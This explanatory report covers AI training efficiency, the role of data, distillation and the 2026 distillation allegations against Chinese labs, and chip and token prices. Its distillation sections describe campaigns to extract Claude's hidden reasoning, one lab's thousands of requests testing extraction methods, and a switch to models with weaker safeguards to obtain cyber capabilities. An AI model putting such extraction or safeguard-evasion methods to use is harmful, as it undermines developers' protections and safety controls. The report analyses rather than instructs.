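If the extrapolation is roughly right, followers with small budgets have seen much less progress than the usual rates suggest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that small training runs gained only about 20-fold in efficiency over ten years, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in that time. Their 2025 text gives this figure for runs of 10^18 FLOP. That doesn't fit their own curves, and a scale nearer 10^16 fits better, because the curves show a 26-fold gain from the Transformer alone at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

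According to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, the MIT results imply a 155-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 for a developer whose training runs stayed at 10^18 FLOP. For a developer whose runs grew with the frontier, the gain was 21,400-fold. Using the same published methods, the smaller developer gained about 1.9-fold a year and the larger one about 3.5-fold. Most of the smaller developer's gain came from one change, the switch to the Transformer.

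Scale dependence changes the result of the earlier example, in which three developers received the same improvements and the richest kept a tenfold advantage. Suppose one developer has a hundred times another's compute and both move from LSTMs to Transformers. If the Transformer's advantage keeps growing 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, the gap between them grows to almost 700-fold, measured by the compute an LSTM would need to match each developer's Transformer.

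But the gap widens only once. After both developers have switched, the richer one still has a hundred times as much Transformer compute, and further scaling doesn't change the method. Whether progress appears to continue depends on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger models that all use the same improved Transformer design. As the models get bigger, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they remain twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so growth by that comparison is zero.

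A follower's savings depend on the baseline. If a leader reached some level in 2023 with a Transformer, a follower in 2026 can save only through improvements made since 2023, so the earlier switch from LSTMs doesn't count. Yet the estimates based on recent models are higher than the long-run rate. Scher's median for scores reached since GPT-4 was a 16-fold fall a year. Those models are essentially all Transformers from after the Chinchilla correction, so neither of the two big changes in the MIT accounting can explain the fall.

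The mixture of experts, a Transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each token, is one possible source of the gains. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that it gives a constant twofold gain, based on published comparisons. Forethought points to two other studies that found larger gains, sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it increases with compute. The mixture of experts would therefore be another published method that helps rich developers most.

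Scale also affects who can discover such methods. A technique that raises efficiency sixfold in a tiny model and hundreds of times in a large one may not look special to a lab that can afford only the tiny model. Josephson discusses Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, far more than an outside researcher has. If the leader publishes a method, a follower doesn't have to discover it, but still needs a large enough run to benefit. DeepSeek-V3 combined several methods that work best at scale. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, far fewer than the 30.8 million that Llama 3.1 405B took on faster chips, but still far beyond a university's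 budget.

Forethought applies the same reasoning to proposals for a legal limit on the size of training runs. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell by two-thirds every year at any scale, a fixed limit would soon become useless unless governments also restricted research. If much of that fall came from scaling up, the limit would remain effective for longer.

### The case for better data

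Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. His best guess is that efficiency currently improves tenfold a year. At that rate, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs aren't that different. He thinks this is partly because efficiency gains depend on scale, and that better data explains a good deal of the rest.

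Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gains come from better training data. He notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mainly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training included large amounts of AI-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the skills that tests measure. He also cites the Phi models as a sign of how much performance has improved for a fixed model size and amount of compute. Developers' spending supports his argument too. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from large AI labs.

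The comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 doesn't isolate the effect of better data, because Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, and training on more text takes more compute. Millidge calls his argument "theoretically just vibes". If he is right, some of the measured progress is narrower than it looks. He guesses that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, a skill that isn't tested because people don't care about it. A follower can reach a certain exam score with much less compute by training on exam-like material, but its model may lack some of the original's other abilities.

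Millidge proposed training model designs from 2022 and 2025 on data from each year, using the same compute, to see whether the change in design or the change in data matters more. He said he would bet heavily on the data.

Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's team ran a fuller version in 2026 and reported it in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one public training recipe and one public dataset. They then trained models from scratch on different combinations of recipe and dataset, with between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, rather than by loss, which depends on the text a model learned from. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold.

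Multiplying those figures gives a 44-fold gain, but the measured gain from changing both together was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. As in the MIT experiments, the separate gains overstated the combined gain.

The experiments by Patel's team and by Gundlach and colleagues hardly overlap, though the two groups seem to disagree about what matters most. Gundlach and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and measured loss, so they could not measure the benefit of better data. Patel's team started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and looked for the best balance of model size and data in every case, which excludes both of the big changes in the MIT accounting. The remaining gain from model improvements is a few-fold over six years, which fits the small effects in the MIT ablations. It also fits the guess in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that core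 learning methods have improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and its proper tuning.

How much the data contributes depends on the test. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did worse than the simpler web text used for the 2019 baseline. This probably reflects the choice of the ten tests more than the quality of the Pile, since patents and code don't help much with everyday multiple-choice questions in English. Other estimates of the data gain are also imprecise. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study that claimed a tenfold gain for its best dataset, but most of the common web datasets in that study were within threefold of one another.

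The gains from better data may also shrink with scale. A small model has little capacity, and junk text wastes some of it, whereas a large model can absorb messy text and still learn the useful parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same pages many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, cleaner web data helps small developers more than large ones, the opposite of the Transformer's effect. Patel's team tested neither synthetic data nor material that experts wrote for training, so their results can't show whether the gains from those sources also shrink.

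### What neither explanation covers

Scale dependence does not easily explain recent progress. Ho observed in 2026 that models had become more capable over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If the gains came mainly from using a few old innovations at ever larger scale, progress should have slowed. Better data explains this observation more easily, as does the spread of reasoning models, which the MIT study left out.

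The data explanation is also incomplete. Ho points out that some estimates designed to exclude synthetic data and models trained on other models' outputs still show very fast progress. Exam-like material is also unlikely to explain the 22,000-fold gain, because Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text. The gain Patel's team found from public datasets is about 1.5-fold a year, well below even the threefold estimate.

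Adding the model side doesn't close the gap, since their combined figure is only 1.57-fold. They suspect that their runs were too small to show the full value of several innovations, and they didn't study post-training. Better data could also change how steeply performance rises with compute, and then the two explanations would overlap. Testing these possibilities would require repeating the crossed experiment at a much larger scale with synthetic data included, which would cost far more than either group's runs.

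The source of an efficiency gain affects how followers can obtain it. A small developer can adopt a published architecture for free but may lack the compute to benefit fully. Better data can help even a small model, but the most valuable data is often private. A follower can't download the worked examples that a leader paid doctors and mathematicians to write, though it may be able to get similar ones by querying the leader's model.

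## Distillation: training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Leading developers routinely distill their own models into smaller versions that cost less to run. A developer can also distill a leading competitor's model by querying it for training examples, and the student may then pick up abilities that the competitor paid to develop.

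### Probabilities or text

At each step, a language model scores every token it could write next and converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. They first divided the scores *z* by a temperature *T*:

*p_i*(*T*) = exp(*z_i*/*T*) / Σ_*j* exp(*z_j*/*T*)

If three candidates have scores of 6, 3 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 95%, 5% and under 1%. A temperature of 3 gives 64%, 24% and 12%, so the student can learn more from the unlikely candidates. For example, a teacher might give a photograph of a dog a small chance of being a wolf and almost no chance of being a lorry, which the student couldn't learn from the label "dog" alone.

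The student then minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

*L* = (1 − λ) *H*(*y*, *q*(1)) + λ*T*² *H*(*p*(*T*), *q*(*T*))

Here *y* is the correct answer, *p* the teacher's probabilities, *q* the student's, and λ the weight on imitating the teacher. *H*(*a*, *b*) = −Σ *a_i* log *b_i* is the cross-entropy, which for a given *a* is lowest when *b* equals *a*. Multiplying by *T*² compensates for a high temperature, which shrinks the second term's influence on training by roughly that factor.

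Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on 10,000 test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the small network was trained to match the large one's outputs, it made 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they adjusted its bias towards answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the probabilities the large network gave to images of other digits had indicated which of them looked like a 3.

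This form of distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, at every step. In practice, this requires access to the teacher's weights. Some paid services return probabilities for a few likely tokens, but not the full set.

The other form needs only paid access. The follower collects text that the teacher wrote and fine-tunes the student on it, which means continuing the training of an existing model on new examples. The loss is the usual one for predicting text:

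*L* = −Σ_*t* log *q*(*x_t* | *x*_1, …, *x*_*t*−1)

where *x_t* is the teacher's token at position *t*. If the teacher samples its text at a temperature of 1, this loss is on average the same as matching its probabilities at that temperature. But each token gives the student one draw from the distribution instead of the whole distribution, so it generally needs more examples to learn the same thing.

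### Copying style, copying ability

DistilBERT, a 2019 model from Hugging Face, is the standard example of how much distillation can save. It was distilled from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of BERT's training compute. The 97% compares their average scores on a set of language-understanding tests, 77.0 for DistilBERT and 79.5 for BERT.

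However, DistilBERT also started with weights copied from half of BERT's layers. Starting from random weights instead lowered its average score by 3.7 points, more than removing any one part of the loss did. So some of the saving came from reusing the teacher's weights, which a customer of a closed model can't do.

In 2023, a Stanford team distilled an OpenAI model using only access to its outputs. They had it write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for under $500, then fine-tuned Meta's smallest LLaMA model on them for under $100. In the team's own blind comparison, the resulting model, Alpaca, won 90 times against the OpenAI model and lost 89 times. Fine-tuning took about 24 chip-hours, whereas Meta had used about 82,000 to train the original LLaMA model.

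Gudibande and colleagues (2023) argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such comparisons were misleading. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the models showed little or no improvement on tests of knowledge and coding. They had learned ChatGPT's style, including its confident tone, without gaining its knowledge. On one set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's accuracy fell from 20% to 15% after fine-tuning on broad imitation data.

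Narrow imitation worked better. When Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples that resembled the test, its score rose to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%. They concluded that the best way to improve open models was to build stronger base models. But a follower with a specific target could still come close to a stronger model on that task for very little money.

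### Learning to reason from a teacher

Reasoning models strengthened the case for distillation because the steps they write out show the student model how to work through a problem. A student that already has the relevant knowledge can learn a lot from these steps.

DeepSeek compared two ways of training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B in its 2025 report on R1, its first major reasoning model. It trained one version by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It fine-tuned the other on about 800,000 examples produced with R1.

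| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500, mathematics problems | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, even though the reinforcement learning ran for more than 10,000 steps. The comparison excludes the cost of making R1, though, and DeepSeek didn't claim distillation could replace the original work. It concluded that going beyond the current limits of intelligence might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

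Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 gives the compute for a similar comparison. An 8-billion-parameter student that had already learned from a teacher's text scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% and took 17,920 chip-hours. Training the same student to match a larger Qwen3 model's probabilities, on answers the student had written, raised its score from 55.0% to 74.4% and took 1,800 chip-hours, about a tenth of the compute. This second method requires the teacher's probabilities, which Alibaba had because it owned the teacher.

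The *s1* experiment (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) used only text, and very little of it. The researchers collected 59,000 questions, had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning for each, and selected 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these for 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems before fine-tuning and 15 afterwards, or 17 when the researchers made it think for longer. It solved 11 when trained on a random 1,000 questions from the same pool, and 16 when trained on all 59,000, which took more than 50 times as much compute. With only 30 problems, a difference of one or two means little, but the improvement from 8 to 15 is probably not chance.

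So few examples probably helped so much because Qwen had already learned most of the mathematics and needed to learn how to use it. The LLaMA models that Gudibande and colleagues used started out far weaker.

Distillation may also teach a student things that reinforcement learning on the same model doesn't. Yue and colleagues (2025) let models try each problem many times and counted how many problems they solved at least once. Reinforcement learning improved the success rate on single attempts, but with enough attempts the original models solved more problems than the trained ones. A distilled model, by contrast, still solved more problems than its original when both had many attempts. On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, while distillation added new ones from the teacher. The result may not hold for much larger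 reinforcement learning runs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports internal research in which distillation from frontier models produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic also says that the student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training examples hardly touch on those subjects. These findings would mean that distillation transfers a wider range of abilities than the 2023 results suggested. But Anthropic gives no scores or sample sizes, so outsiders can't compare its claims with the published experiments.

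### Who pays for the teacher

The total cost of one student is:

*cost* = *S* + *Q* + *R*/*n*

*S* is the cost of training the student, *Q* the cost of having the teacher produce outputs, *R* the cost of creating the teacher, and *n* the number of uses that share *R*. A follower that queries someone else's model pays *S* and *Q*, and the access fee in *Q* may include a small contribution to *R*. DistilBERT's 3% covers only the student. If Google had trained BERT only to make DistilBERT, the total would have been 103% of BERT's compute for a slightly worse model.

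Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this trade-off with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters, training students to match the teacher's probabilities. When a teacher already existed, or would be used for many students, distillation beat ordinary training up to an amount of compute that grew with the student's size. When the developer needed only one student and also had to train the teacher, it was generally better to use all the compute to train the student directly. With enough compute and data, a student eventually performed as well without a teacher.

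Distillation saves a follower money mostly because the teacher's developer has already paid for the research, and the saving shrinks as the follower nears the frontier. A follower two years behind can learn from models far better than its own. Once it catches up, it has no stronger model to query and faces much the same research costs as the leader.

There are some ways around this limit. A follower can train a student on one company's model for mathematics and another's for coding, producing a student that beats each teacher at something. It can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts instead of writing answers, which may remain useful for longer because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A model can also teach itself. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), Hübotter and colleagues gave a model feedback on its own attempts, then trained it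 to match, without the feedback, the probabilities it had produced with the feedback. The model learned faster than with standard reinforcement learning on science and programming tasks. The leader can use this method too, so it gives followers no special advantage.

### The allegations of 2026

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have trained on its models' outputs without permission. The allegations became much more specific in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of covertly using its Claude models to train their own. Anthropic's September report covered four more Chinese companies and gave new figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot. The figures count exchanges, each consisting of a request and the model's reply.

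| Company | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
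| SenseTime | not named | no figure |

Between the two disclosures, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba. The letter cited 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. These dates overlap with the period in the table, so the two figures shouldn't be added together.

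In a letter to a House committee on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI also said that Chinese companies had moved from collecting models' reasoning to longer processes that combine synthetic data, data cleaning and further training on preferred answers. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

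In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy.

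Few of the accused companies have replied in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February allegations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who said distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

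China's Commerce Ministry responded the day after the US agencies issued their advisory. It called the claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The response defends distillation in general more than it answers the specific claims about who sent which requests.

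DeepSeek had addressed the older accusation in 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. The company said R1's reinforcement learning had not relied on copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It also said it had not deliberately added synthetic data to the pre-training of V3, R1's base model, but that the web pages in the training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Some distillation can therefore happen without the developer querying the teacher model, because the teacher's users post its answers online.

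### What the volumes can show

Anthropic says it linked the activity to specific companies with high confidence, using request metadata, network addresses and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and has long argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But some of the details would be odd to invent. Anthropic says it noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

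The government advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But neither model had been released by mid-2025, and the original R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the list can't explain how the original R1 got so close to OpenAI's models.

The number of exchanges is only a rough guide to the amount of text, because an exchange can be a one-line answer or hours of work on a program. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens of output, they would contain 151 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 18 trillion that Alibaba used to train Qwen2.5-72B. At 10,000 tokens each, the share would be about 8%. Either amount would be small for pre-training but very large for fine-tuning, where s1 used 1,000 examples and DeepSeek's own distillation experiment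 used 800,000.

Many of the exchanges weren't straightforward training examples. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's replies as if they came from its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of them for training. Over ten days, Zhipu used most of its more than 3 million exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Other companies used Claude to grade answers, write code for their training systems and run experiments. All of this could help a follower, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how much, because a customer's question about a spreadsheet counts the same as a carefully chosen mathematics proof.

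The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to cost. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $25 per million, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost about $7.6 million, and the 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would cost only $7,500. The US agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. That could mean access fees, which may have been small, or the cost of creating the teacher model, which is huge but which DeepSeek never had to pay.

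### How much of catching up it explains

No one has published an estimate of how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about the September disclosures. Anthropic says the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, and Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency gains didn't rest on engineering alone. Both statements could be true whether the share is a tenth or a half.

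Anthropic's *2028* (2026) comes closest to quantifying how much distillation shortens the lead. It estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and says that a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible if governments stop both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. The increase would reflect both measures and whatever else happens before 2028. Anthropic presents the longer lead as a policy goal and doesn't say how much of the increase would come from stopping distillation.

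The estimates of catch-up progress allow only a crude estimate of distillation's share. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models known to be distilled, and their line fitting gave a median fall in training compute of 10-fold a year. Scher included such models and got 16-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the difference is about a sixth of Scher's figure. Distillation's actual share could be much larger, or zero, because the two analyses used different test scores, the individual results behind both medians varied enormously, and the first analysis may include models whose developers didn't disclose that they were distilled.

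Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February figures were too few to make a noticeable difference to its models. In s1, a thousand examples had a large effect, but the model had little prior training in long reasoning and was tested mainly on mathematics and science. A company that already trains on millions of its own examples would gain less from another 150,000, so the s1 result is compatible with Lambert's argument. His argument is weaker against the September figures, which are 80 times higher for DeepSeek alone.

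There are other reasons to doubt that distillation explains most of the catch-up. Nearly all the experiments above fine-tuned a capable base model that someone had already paid to train. A few million queries to Claude would not have replaced the 2.8 million chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3's final training run. Anthropic says that followers need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, and credits the Chinese labs with world-class talent. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that distilled copies don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

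Even so, compute may be the wrong measure of how much distillation helps. The teacher's examples could matter a great deal while replacing only a small fraction of a follower's computing, if they save it a year of working out how to train a reasoning model. A better test would train the same large model twice, once with the teacher's outputs and once without, and let the developer spend what the outputs would have cost on something else in the second run. The companies that could run such a test have little reason to publish the results.

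### Hidden reasoning and restricted access

The experiments suggest that written-out reasoning is the most valuable thing a teacher model can provide, so hiding it should make copying more expensive. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. The s1 experiment relied on a Gemini model whose reasoning was visible at the time. A follower that sees only the final answer has to reconstruct the steps, for instance by having its own model try the problem many times and keeping the attempts that reach the same answer. This takes compute, and it fails on problems that the follower's model can't solve at all.

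A developer can also make the visible text less useful for distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the US agencies' suggestions, which include limiting the depth of reasoning, varying the style of responses and quietly sending suspected distillers to a weaker model. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani and colleagues tested a method that biases the teacher model's word choice to make its reasoning worse training material. On mathematics problems, student models learned much less from these outputs than from ordinary ones produced at a similar level of teacher accuracy. But stronger protection also made the teacher less accurate, so paying customers would get worse answers too.

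Anthropic's September report gives some evidence that such measures hinder followers. One lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. Zhipu gave up on extracting cyber capabilities from Anthropic's Fable model after Fable's safeguards ruined the results. It switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. A follower needs only one strong model with weak safeguards to train on, so a developer's defences may do little if its competitors don't have them too.

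Account bans seem to cause shorter interruptions, since the companies have returned through resellers and new fraudulent accounts.

None of this shows how much the cost has risen. The volumes went up after February, when Anthropic had already announced countermeasures. The defences might have failed, followers might now need more attempts for each useful example, or Anthropic might have become better at noticing them. No company has published what a follower pays for a given improvement in its model before and after a defence is introduced, which we would need to know to tell these explanations apart.

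Withholding a model from general release is the only defence against distillation with no recorded failure. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. But a model that few people can query also has few paying customers.

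## Prices of hardware and of running models

A follower needs chips to train a model and to run it each time someone uses it. Running a trained model is called inference. Developers buy computation by the chip or by the hour. Their customers usually pay per token, but they want a finished task, such as a correct answer to a science question.

*cost of a task = tokens used × price per token*

Cheaper chips lower the cost of a token, but a task can still get dearer if the model writes more tokens to complete it.

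### A unit of computation

Epoch AI estimates that, over the long run, leading AI chips deliver around 30% more performance per dollar each year, which lowers the price of a FLOP by 23% a year. For the years since 2023, it gives a rate of 49%, which lowers the price by 33% a year. Neither rate is unusual for computing. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on Epoch AI's latest price study, reports that the price of computing in general fell 1.51-fold a year between 1940 and 2001.

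To calculate the trend, Epoch AI takes the price of an eight-chip server when the chip is released, divides it by eight and adjusts for inflation. The resulting price per chip includes the server and the connections between chips, but not electricity or cooling. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also leaves these out. Because the method uses release prices, the trend doesn't reflect later price increases caused by shortages.

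Chip rents can change much faster than release prices. DeepSeek's figures for V3's final training run, $5.6 million and 2.8 million chip-hours, imply a rent of $2 per chip-hour in late 2024. If that rent doubled, the same run would cost $11.2 million, but the trend in release prices would not change.

### The shortages of 2026

There is good evidence that AI hardware became scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, had announced plans to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and that its customers were still asking for more.

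Memory prices have gone up. On his personal blog, Martin Alderson shows the price of DDR5-5200, a common type, rising from $110 in May 2025 to $415 in December. AI chips mostly use a different, faster kind of memory, so this doesn't directly measure their cost. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts memory at nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips in May 2026. At that share, a 50% rise in the price of the memory they use would raise component costs by about a third. The price buyers pay might rise by a smaller percentage, because it also includes the chipmaker's margin.

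A shortage of power delays data centres more than it raises their cost. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, so over five years operating costs are only about a tenth of the total. Even if those costs were all for electricity, doubling its price would raise the total by only 11%. But a data centre can't run without a grid connection. Alderson lists power, computing hardware, memory and construction labour as likely causes of delay, and expects supply to stay tight until new chip factories open in 2028.

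The shortages have therefore reversed the price decline for some components, but it is less clear whether they have for computation as a whole. Some buyers may have noticed limits on use before higher prices. Developers complained in 2026 of tighter rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use a model, and of AI companies blocking third-party tools. Followers that have to rent computing power are also more exposed to the shortages than leaders, since five large cloud companies own over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

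Still, hardware gains are small beside the efficiency gains in training. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, they save as much in two months as chips improving by 49% save in a year. At the older estimate of threefold a year, it takes a little over four months. A doubling of chip rents would cancel just under four months of progress in methods at the tenfold rate, or about seven and a half months at the threefold rate. A follower that can't get enough chips at any price could be delayed much longer.

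### A token at a fixed quality

The steepest recorded declines are in the price per token at a given level of model quality. In 2025, Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match an earlier score on each of six tests. That price fell between 9- and 900-fold a year depending on the test and score, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest declines came from the most recent year of data, so Epoch AI was less sure they would last.

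The price of matching the performance of an older model, GPT-3.5, fell similarly, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. That is a drop of over 280-fold in about two years, or roughly 19-fold a year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu, an Oxford researcher, combined thousands of listed prices with a capability scale built from test scores, then estimated how the price of a token changed at constant capability. In the main estimate, it fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The listed price of any one model fell only about 7% a year. Nearly all the decline at constant capability came from new models that were more capable than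 the old ones but cost about the same.

Epoch AI's focus on the cheapest models explains less than half of the gap between the two studies. Zhu also tracked the lowest price of a model above the median capability of January 2025, and it fell only about 1.6-fold a year. The lowest price above the 75th percentile fell 2.3-fold a year. The choice of dates probably matters more, because Zhu's data begin after most of the period Epoch AI studied. The capability scale also affects the estimate. When Zhu removed six tests that models may have trained on, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated yearly fall in price dropped to about 30%.

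The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the smaller versions of GPT-5 entered the data. The index rose slightly from January to July 2026, although the uncertainty is large enough that it may have fallen. The hardware shortages might have contributed to this pause, as might a lack of cheap new models.

At the end of July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Even if scarcity had kept token prices up earlier in the year, it didn't prevent these cuts.

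### Cost or margin

A company can lower its price without lowering its costs. Suppose a million tokens cost $2 to produce, and the only company with a good enough model charges $10 for them. If a rival appears and the price drops to $2.50, customers pay a quarter of what they did, but the tokens still cost $2 to produce. Epoch AI attributes falling token prices to both competition and efficiency.

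According to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*, GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens in March 2026. About four months later, Luna matched its test score at $0.20 and $1.20, or 12.5 times less per token. Luna's prices followed an 80% cut, which implies that it had cost $1 and $6 before. The newer model therefore accounts for a 2.5-fold fall in price, and the cut accounts for the remaining fivefold.

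OpenAI cut the price of Luna, bringing it close to the prices of DeepSeek's V4 models. Willison (2026), in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, reports that OpenAI explained the cut by saying it had used its larger GPT-5.6 Sol model to make inference more efficient, for example by finding calculations to do in advance. OpenAI hasn't said how much of the cut came out of its margin, and outsiders can't work it out from the price.

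Competition might also explain why new capabilities lose their price premium so quickly. Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought*, published in September 2026, found that the cost of a given score fell by an average of 66% a quarter just after a model first reached it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, those rates compound to about 75-fold and 4.7-fold declines. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the first company to offer an ability may charge extra for its scarcity until rivals arrive. Epoch AI's study didn't check this explanation, and the slowdown in price declines was clear on only three of its five tests.

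### A finished task

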